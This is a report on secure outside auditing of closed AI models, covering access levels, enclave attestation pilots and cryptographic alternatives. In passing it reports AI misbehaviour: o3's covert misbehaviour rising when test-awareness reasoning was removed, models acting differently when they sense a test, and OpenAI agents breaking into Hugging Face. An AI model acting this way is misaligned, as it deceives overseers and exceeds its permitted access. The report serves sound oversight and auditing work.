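# Trusted Hosts or Cryptographic Proof for Outside Access to Closed AI Models

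## Outside access to closed models and what each side needs assured

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights secret. Outsiders can use it only through a product such as a chat window, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it text and get text back.

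Auditors are outsiders who test or inspect a closed model, usually to learn whether it could do serious harm or whether the developer's statements about its safety are true. They may work for private firms, universities or governments. The model normally runs on the developer's machines, so auditors have to trust the developer on many points, and the developer has to trust them with whatever it lets them see. One proposed remedy is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the code it has loaded, so that an outsider can check what is running without relying on the word of the machine's owner. Another is to find an institution that both sides trust, or to use a contract or law with penalties large enough to deter cheating. Whether institutions can replace attestation depends on what each side needs assured, which depends in turn on what the auditor needs to see.

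### Why developers guard the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND described the weights as an AI company's crown jewels. A developer pays for data, research and an enormous amount of computing to produce them, and a thief gets the result without that expense. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the model's layers, but may be able to infer it from the weights. A stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, which is why RAND treated theft as a possible matter of national security as well as of commerce. A leak cannot be reversed, and by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

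Weights are easier to guard than research insights because they are very large files that a company can keep on a few secured servers. RAND noted in a later report that research insights are held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Outside auditors add to these worries. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sorts the dangers into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised login credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. Several of these don't require a copy of the weights, so a developer that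 keeps the weights secure still has reasons to limit what an auditor may do.

### What auditors want beyond a chat window

The usual vocabulary for degrees of access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access is unrestricted and includes the weights.

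An auditor needs only black-box access to run a test set, such as several hundred questions about breaking into computer networks, and count the correct answers. Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every audit should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, works whatever the system's design, and is easy to repeat. An auditor can find failures this way but cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

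Grey-box access can include a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Casper and colleagues described a test that uses activations to look for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. They presented it as a white-box method, but it doesn't require access to the weights. An auditor who wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no internal representation of the user's politics to pander to. This is much stronger evidence than finding no pattern in a collection of answers, which is the most an auditor could do with outputs alone.

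White-box access lets auditors run tests that change the model. Safety training can suppress a dangerous skill without removing it, so an auditor may want to train the model a little further to see whether the skill comes back, using their own loss function (the formula that training is meant to minimise).

The use of these labels is not entirely consistent. Casper and colleagues counted all fine-tuning (the term for such further training) as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, counted fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and reserved the white-box label for custom loss functions. For security, the most important distinction is whether the auditor can see the weights. By that distinction, reading selected activations is grey-box access, but it still carries risks. Charnock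 and colleagues warned that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its architecture, and that activations and gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes) might let an attacker recover some of the weights.

Casper and colleagues also described an arrangement they called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. An auditor therefore has little technical need to possess the parameters, but does need someone who possesses them to run the auditor's code honestly.

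The case for examining models' internals has grown stronger as models have become better at telling tests from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, reviewed the evidence. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers deleted the passages of reasoning in which the model speculated that it was being tested, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Such speculation does not always appear in written reasoning. Anthropic found signs of it in the written reasoning of its Mythos Preview model 0.8% of the time, and in the model's internal states 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research tests models for deception and would benefit from deeper access, but the Mythos figures come from the developer. They imply that an outsider who could read only the model's text would have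 missed most of the cases.

### What internals add to an audit

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, and how far more data or compute can make up for not having it. Access ranged from the model's answer, to the raw scores or probabilities behind it, to the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or recorded exchanges the auditor could use. Compute was the size of the probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. For each combination of access, data and compute, they trained 64 probes with different random seeds and recorded how well the probes did on three tasks.

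In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. More access to the models' internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is itself a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

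The manipulation task gave the opposite result. In this task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while keeping the apparent confidence about the same. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Probes that saw only the model's prediction stayed at about 0.50 regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to raw scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is far from reliable detection, though the average includes the smallest probes and audits with a single query per model.

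The lie-detection tests used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Giving probes the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully replace that layer. On average, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes trained on 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92. The benefit also varied by model. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule calibrated on one model may not suit another. Even with every resource, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

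These are small experiments, and two of the three used toy classifiers with five input numbers each. The manipulation task is also limited as evidence about closed models, because the cheating developer ran the right model on the wrong input and then handed over the true activations from that run. Nobody tested a developer who swapped the model or made up the activations. Goyal and colleagues suggested that faking many layers consistently would be harder than flipping an answer, which is plausible, but their experiment does not show it. They also left out the length of the audit, which can be a tight constraint. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

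Even so, the results narrow the dispute. An auditor measuring a fairness gap can probably rely on more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but one looking for deception or manipulation needs that access. Both still need to know that the answers came from the right model.

### The two-sided problem

Auditors have secrets to protect too, although most discussion of access concerns the developer's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to describe the conflict. P<sub>M</sub> is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> is the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R<sub>M</sub> is the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual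 privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning that each side requires some information that the other wants to keep private. "Information" here includes assurances, such as an assurance that what the other side has handed over is accurate.

The first overlap contains activations, training details, and versions of the model without safeguards. The second, less obviously, contains the auditor's test questions. The developer does not strictly need to read them, but it wants to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets carefully, and the natural way to find out is to watch the auditor work, which exposes the questions.

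Exposure can ruin a test, because a later model may score well from memory if the questions get into its training data. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully private one. Tests of weapons or hacking knowledge may also contain dangerous material. Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat, too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other readings to infer that a car was undergoing an official emissions test, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system being tested.

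Testing a closed model from outside requires moving the weights, the tests, or both. The developer loses control of its most valuable property if the weights go to the auditor's machines. If the auditor sends its tests to the developer's machines instead, it exposes them, and the developer also decides which model they run on. A third party can host both, but each side must then either trust the host or have a way to check it.

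### An example, and five claims

Suppose a developer has trained a new model but not yet released it. An auditor wants to run a private set of prompts through the model and read its activations, to see whether they encode that the model is being tested or that it is saying something false. The developer could secretly connect the auditor to a safer version, the same model after extra training in caution. The activations would have the right dimensions and the answers would be fluent, but the audit would describe a model that the public never gets. An honest developer could cause the same problem by accident, if an engineer connected the wrong version or if the model changed between the audit and the release.

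For the audit to be worth anything to everyone concerned, five claims have to hold.

| Claim | How it could fail in this example | Who needs the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The right model ran | The developer supplies the safer version | The auditor, and anyone who relies on the audit |
| The computation was faithful | The right model runs, but on other prompts, or someone alters the activations | The auditor and those who rely on the audit; the developer too, if someone else is the host |
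| The weights did not leak | The auditor or host copies them, or rebuilds part of them from activations | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous |
| The tests did not leak | The developer or host records the prompts | The auditor, and a government whose secrets the tests contain |
| The report gives the findings in full | The developer cuts a passage, or the auditor softens one to keep a client | Regulators, customers, insurers and the public |

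Researchers have mostly studied whether a provider serves the model it claims to serve as a consumer protection problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises one model and serves another, perhaps a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, or a fine-tuned variant. Such a provider usually wants to save money, but one being audited would want to look safe and would most likely substitute a fine-tuned variant.

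The customer's main defence is to compare the answers statistically with those the advertised model should give. *API-TAIL* (2026) shows that this is hard because a dishonest provider can send each request to the substitute with some small probability ρ and answer the rest honestly. At ρ = 0.05, a batch of 100 queries contains about five answers from the substitute. The test must also avoid accusing honest providers that run the same model with different settings, and *API-TAIL* allows at most a one-in-ten chance of flagging an honest service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also concludes that methods relying on outputs alone often work poorly against realistic substitution. The auditor in the example is worse off than a customer of an openly available model, who can obtain a genuine copy for comparison, because no outsider has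 a genuine copy of an unreleased closed model.

Bucknall and colleagues suggested giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help honest parties avoid mistakes, but the developer could attach an identifier to any version, so outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for which version they were using.

The claim about full findings differs from the others because it concerns what people do after the computation ends. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complained in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative results. Developers have a legitimate interest in output control, the rules and filters on what an auditor may take away, but they can also use it to hide embarrassing results. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated OpenAI agents' break-in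 at the AI company Hugging Face in August 2026, the terms of the investigation let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report.

### Two kinds of assurance

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) distinguishes institutional mechanisms for supporting claims about AI, which work through values, incentives and accountability, from software and hardware mechanisms. Institutional assurance depends on a body's incentives, competence, legal duties and exposure to punishment. If a government institute hosts the model and states that the right version ran, the reliability of that statement depends on the institute's skill, its independence and what it would lose by lying.

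Cryptographic assurance lets a party check a claim by computation instead of relying on the host's word. The check may use attestation or a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct. The appeal, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), is that outsiders could confirm key properties of an AI workload, such as how much computation it used, without access to the model itself. In the example, the developer would commit in advance to a fingerprint of the model, and the auditor would check that the machine had loaded a model with that fingerprint. Statistical tests of outputs are neither kind of assurance, but they provide evidence that can support either.

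Assurance of both kinds can work by deterring a breach, preventing it or detecting it. A confidentiality agreement deters leaks because the auditor expects to be penalized for them. An interface that never returns the weights prevents the auditor from copying them directly, whatever the auditor's intentions. A log of who connected and what they did detects breaches if somebody honest keeps and reads it. Deterrence depends on detection, since nobody can punish a breach that stays hidden. Institutional measures do not always work in one of these ways and technical measures in another. A guarded room without a network connection is an institutional measure that prevents breaches, while attestation on its own only detects the wrong code. Attestation can also prevent harm if the auditor withholds the tests until the fingerprint matches.

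Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which demand much more once an auditor has to allow for deliberate deception. At the lowest level, the auditor works through an API for a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, the auditor has grey-box access for months and compares the statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The third level should catch most concealment. Only the fourth is meant to hold against a well-resourced cheat, and the proposed methods combine hardware attestation with unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several independent audit teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither of the top two levels feasible yet.

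The value of each form of protection depends on whether the damage can be undone. A developer cannot undo a leak of its weights, so it will care most about prevention and much less about learning of the theft later. An auditor whose questions have leaked can write new ones with some effort. If the auditor in the example discovers the safer version in time, it can rerun the audit on the right one. But comparing signatures with the deployed model has to wait until deployment, and by then the developer has already made the release decision that the audit was supposed to inform.

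## How attestation works and what pilots have shown

Attestation can catch a swapped model before the audit begins, instead of after the release. It depends on an enclave, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a key created when the enclave starts and destroyed when the enclave stops. The attestation is the chip's signed statement about the code in the enclave.

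*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains enclaves as a defence against an untrustworthy computing provider, who might read a customer's data, or run a different program and return false results. An audit has two such customers, and both need to know what the enclave's software will do with their secrets before they share them.

### An attested audit from start to finish

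In the running example, an auditor wants to put private prompts through an unreleased model and read its activations. The developer and the auditor first agree on the code. The developer supplies the inference code that runs the model, and the auditor supplies the test code that feeds in the prompts, records activations from certain layers and trains a classifier on them. The developer searches the auditor's code for anything that could copy weights into the results, and the auditor searches the developer's code for anything that could send the prompts elsewhere.

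They also have to examine the software underneath. Trask and colleagues point out that if someone left a remote-login service on, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had attested to it. An enclave therefore needs a minimal operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and tight limits on outgoing messages.

Some of the code may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on breaking programs down into elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which reveal no secrets. Each side may black out passages of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which sends data out of the enclave. This probably protects the prompts better than the weights. Simple arithmetic can copy a weight into the results, which leave the enclave, so a developer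 would still want to read the auditor's code or cap the size of the output.

One side, or a cloud company they have hired, then starts the enclave. As the software loads, from the firmware up to the audit program, each layer computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short number that changes if the code changes. Together these hashes make up the measurement. The enclave also generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a matching private key, which never leaves it.

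The developer and the auditor each send the enclave a nonce, a random number that they have not used before. Each gets back a report (*m*, *pk*, *n*), where *m* is the measurement, *pk* the enclave's public key and *n* the nonce, with the chip's signature over all three. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for it. Each side then checks three things:

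- The signature is valid, so the report came from a genuine chip.
- *m* has the expected value, so the enclave loaded the agreed software.
- *n* is the number that this side has just sent, so nobody is replaying a report from an earlier, honest run.

The two sides need a reproducible build to know what value of *m* to expect. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program and so the same hash. The auditor can compile the code or rely on any outsider who has. Without a reproducible build, *m* shows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one.

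If every check succeeds, the developer encrypts the weights with a fresh key, encrypts that key with *pk*, and sends both to the enclave, which alone can decrypt them. The auditor does the same with the prompts. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a variant in which a key-management service holds the decryption key and releases it only to an enclave with the right attestation.

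Measuring the software doesn't necessarily cover the weights, which can be loaded later as data. To catch a substitution, the agreed program has to hash the weights when they arrive and compare the result with the fingerprint the developer committed to beforehand. If the developer in the example sends the safer version, the hashes differ and the program stops before the auditor has released any prompts. The same check catches an engineer who connects the wrong version by accident. However, a developer who planned the deception early enough could commit to the fingerprint of the safer version, and every check would succeed. The hash ties the audit to one set of weights, but showing that customers get the same set requires another check on the released product.

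In the last step of the example, the program trains the auditor's classifier inside the enclave, returns its accuracy for each layer and discards the activations. Before the enclave shuts down, the chip can sign a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test and the result. A regulator can later use this statement to confirm that the figures in the audit report match the result. This would expose an altered figure, but not a second test that the auditor ran and left out, unless the enclave publishes every result automatically.

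All of this assumes that the chip maker is honest and that nobody has broken the enclave. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers the technology not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

### The 2024 trial with public stand-ins

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used any secret material. GPT-2, an old and very small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs large models.

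Each organisation also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could use the mocks to write the test and then submit it to both organisations. Both reviewed and signed the code before the enclave ran it. Only the researcher who started the job received the result.

With everyone on a call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the job. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. They complained about the amount of technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon that a web browser shows for a secure connection. Half an hour is quick for two organisations using a new tool, but the job involved only five rows of public data, so they had little to disagree about. The researcher could also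 see the model's whole architecture, which the developer of a closed model would be unlikely to allow.

### Linking the audited model to the released one

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure beyond the audit itself. In their design, the enclave publishes the signed link between model, test and result to a transparency log, a public record of attestations. The developer later offers the model to customers from another enclave, where software hashes the weights as they load and stops if the hash does not match the fingerprint in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

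A developer who had submitted the safer version would then have to sell that version or sell the other one without a valid attestation. Customers and regulators would notice a missing attestation only if they expected one.

The design requires developers to serve customers from enclaves, an approach that large developers are beginning to explore. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on the subject. They mainly want to keep customers' prompts private. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has also publicly committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes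 attestation for a different public use, in which an agency scores grant applications with a model that must be hidden from applicants in case they tailor their applications to it.

A hash changes whenever the weights do, even if the model behaves almost identically. This is a practical problem because developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues let the developer do this inside an enclave, which then publishes an attestation that the small version came from the large one. Others still have to accept an audit of the small version as a fair approximation of an audit of the large one.

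The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language, and repeated the runs on ordinary machines for comparison.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General-knowledge accuracy |
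|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much because Amazon's system needs a larger machine to host it. Schnabl and colleagues also report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their own prices give that ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and a ratio of about 48 for the enclave. By either figure, most of the expense came from not using a GPU. The enclave did not cause the loss of accuracy either, since the processors without one scored about as badly. All three processor runs used a heavily quantized model with a shorter context, and the GPU run did not.

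Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. The overhead in later measurements was well below that.

### The double-blind test of a Google model

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave. This time both sides had real secrets to protect.

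The pilot consisted of two tests. In one, AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI is new to such work, and Brundage described it in *The Launch of AVERI* as an action-oriented think tank that planned some pilot audits but did not intend to become the auditor itself.

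OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. In its test, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them. The pilot was a black-box test because the evaluators received no data from inside the model.

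The hardware was an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, in Google's own cloud. At two bytes per parameter, that memory holds about 40 billion parameters, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. Google calls the model "frontier-class", but it is one of the company's lighter models and was no longer new. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and by March 2026 Google had published results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026).

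The secrecy of the prompts depended on Google more than the name "double-blind" suggests. In Trask and colleagues' general account, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that Google's inference code included proprietary parts that the evaluators could not inspect, because rewriting them with open components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

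These concessions matter little if the danger is prompts accidentally entering the training data, which was the main concern in Google's announcement, but they matter a good deal if the auditor suspects the developer wants to read the test. The technical report also describes no check that the weights matched the version Google offers to customers, so the evaluators seem to have relied on Google's statement of which model they were testing. The report gives neither scores nor the number of prompts. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations with real secrets can agree to such a test, but weaker evidence of how secure the test is.

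### Inspecting internals inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for auditors who need more than a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued for this kind of secure access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) describes the later design, which puts the model in an enclave and adds two layers, one to control what the auditor can ask for and one to control what can leave.

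The first layer is an instrumentation interface, a fixed set of requests that return information about the model's workings but not its parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four kinds of request. An auditor can record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, obtain gradients for each part of the input, and, in a model built from specialised sub-networks called experts, see which experts handle a given input. The list does not include training the model further, so an auditor would need another arrangement to test whether training brings back a suppressed skill.

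The second layer, which the design calls a governed egress pipeline, controls outputs. A rough calculation shows why it is needed. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations of two bytes. One token then yields 1.3 megabytes, and 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens yield about 655 gigabytes, which is more than the weights of a 300-billion-parameter model occupy at the same precision. Activations are not weights, but an auditor allowed to export that much data could be taking almost anything. The accuracy of a classifier trained inside the enclave fits in a few bytes, so much of output control consists of running the analysis there and exporting only the conclusions.

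*Auditor in a box* takes this further by putting an openly available language model in the enclave as the auditor. The model could read confidential material and release only its findings, though both sides would have to trust its judgement.

The Pour Demain design also offers three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that developers will accept at least one. Pour Demain says the underlying enclave technology is ready for production but the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested. Its later technical brief describes a step toward that layer, in which vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, was run on a large model in an enclave.

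### Size, speed and debugging

Pour Demain's experiment is the best public evidence on whether large models can run in confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in this mode. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform and sells such services. A year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology.

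GLM-5.1 ran 6.7% slower in confidential mode during ordinary use and 33.4% slower with the interpretability tool attached. Confidential mode encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, which adds a delay that grows with the number of messages. Each token requires hundreds of instructions from the processor, so the serving software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The interpretability tool has to copy out activations between layers, which a replay would skip, so it turns the recording off and the processor sends the instructions individually.

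McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by turning the recording off without attaching the tool. In those runs, which appear to have used a different model, confidential mode added 33.1% to the time, compared with 38.3% with the tool attached. The tool itself caused a larger slowdown. Outside confidential mode, attaching it raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, a factor of 3.5. Confidential mode then raised the time to 2.168 seconds. An auditor who can accept the slowdown from looking inside a model can probably accept the further slowdown from doing so in an enclave. Software that turns off the recording only for the layers of interest might reduce both slowdowns.

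The largest models now exceed a trillion parameters and need more than one machine, so Trask and colleagues name clusters with encrypted connections between machines as the next milestone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not analyze the security of connections between GPUs, and the team that ran the 2024 trial warned that the timing of traffic in a cluster could reveal information about a model's design.

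Debugging is awkward at any size. Enclaves switch off breakpoints, traces and performance counters because an operator could use them to spy on the computation. If a job fails, engineers can't look inside to see why. They have to reproduce the fault outside the enclave with a mock model, which may not have the same fault. Auditors also have to plan every measurement in advance, whereas researchers studying a model's internals usually look at one result before deciding what to try next. Each new idea would need another round of code review. Review was the slow part in 2024, and Trask and colleagues still call it, together with legal agreements, the main bottleneck in 2026.

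### Cryptography without enclaves

Mathematical methods can give some of the same assurances without requiring trust in a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. The developer publishes a commitment *c* = *H*(*θ*), the hash of the weights *θ*. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the developer then proves that it knows some *θ* that hashes to *c* and for which the model gives *y* on input *x*. The auditor learns that the committed model produced the answer, but nothing else about the weights.

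Cryptographic proofs take too much computation to be practical for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports overheads of thousands of times the normal computation, with up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about three days. The method also exposes the auditor's secrets to the developer, who needs the prompt to compute the answer and the proof.

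Secure multi-party computation protects both sides' inputs. For example, two millionaires can use it to learn which is richer without disclosing their fortunes. In one common form, each secret number *w* is split into two shares, a random number *r* and the difference *w* − *r*, calculated so that neither share alone reveals anything about *w*. The developer and the auditor each hold one share. They can add secret numbers by adding their shares separately, but to multiply two secret numbers they have to exchange messages. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, along with other operations that are even harder to carry out on shares, so the two sides spend far more time communicating than computing.

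Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, avoids most of this traffic but needs far more computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale of AI models. An enclave can answer the millionaires' question with much less overhead. Both millionaires inspect the program, check the attestation, send in their balances and read the result.

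Jin and colleagues propose a compromise that uses an enclave only for spot checks. The developer runs the model on ordinary machines, records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and sends the auditor hashes of these records. The auditor then picks blocks at random. An enclave loads the weights of each chosen block, recomputes its output from the recorded input, and compares the result with the recorded output, allowing for small rounding differences. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is false and the auditor checks *k* blocks, the chance of catching at least one false block is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A substitute model that differs in every block fails the first check. If only one block in 20 differs, a single check has a 5% chance of finding it, and 45 checks across repeated runs have about a 90% chance.

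The scheme suits models too large for an enclave, and it can cover training, which needs much more memory than running a finished model. But because the main computation runs on the developer's ordinary machines, the developer sees every prompt. An auditor could use the scheme with questions that are already public or that the auditor is willing to use only once.

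## What attestation leaves to trust

Even if every check in the running example succeeds, the auditor learns something fairly narrow. Bicakci notes that in the grant-scoring design, attestation can show that the declared model processed the unmodified input and that nobody altered the output afterwards, but not that the model judged well.

An audit depends on five claims. Attestation establishes the first, that the computation was carried out faithfully, for anyone who trusts the hardware and the code. It establishes the next three only under further conditions, and it does little to support the last.

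| Claim | What attestation contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The computation was faithful | The agreed code handled the inputs, and the chip signed the result | Whether the hardware is sound and the code does what its reviewers believe |
| The right model ran | The weights matched the fingerprint that the developer committed to | Whether that fingerprint belongs to the model the developer uses or will release |
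| The weights did not leak | Only an enclave running the agreed code could decrypt them | Whether the hardware and code are sound, and what the permitted outputs reveal |
| The tests did not leak | The same protection for the prompts | The same doubts |
| The report gives the findings in full | Readers can compare a published figure with the signed result | Which tests the auditor chose, and what the report omits or plays down |

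An auditor who picks easy tests gets a valid signature on a flattering result. A developer with the right to redact the report can cut the paragraph that explains a bad one. Better chips would not solve these problems, which are matters for contracts and professional rules.

### The chip maker's keys

A signature from the chip can be trusted only because the manufacturer vouches for the key that produced it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the origin of these keys as the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report about any software, even without the chip.

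An auditor of a large model usually has to trust two manufacturers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the auditor checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the Nvidia GPU. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, says that users of the technology have to trust AMD, AMD's firmware and microcode, and the standard encryption algorithms.

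Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because every enclave holds the weights and prompts, and breaking any one of them exposes both. A developer whose main fear is theft would probably refuse. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders inspect part of the hardware, but not the factory that makes it.

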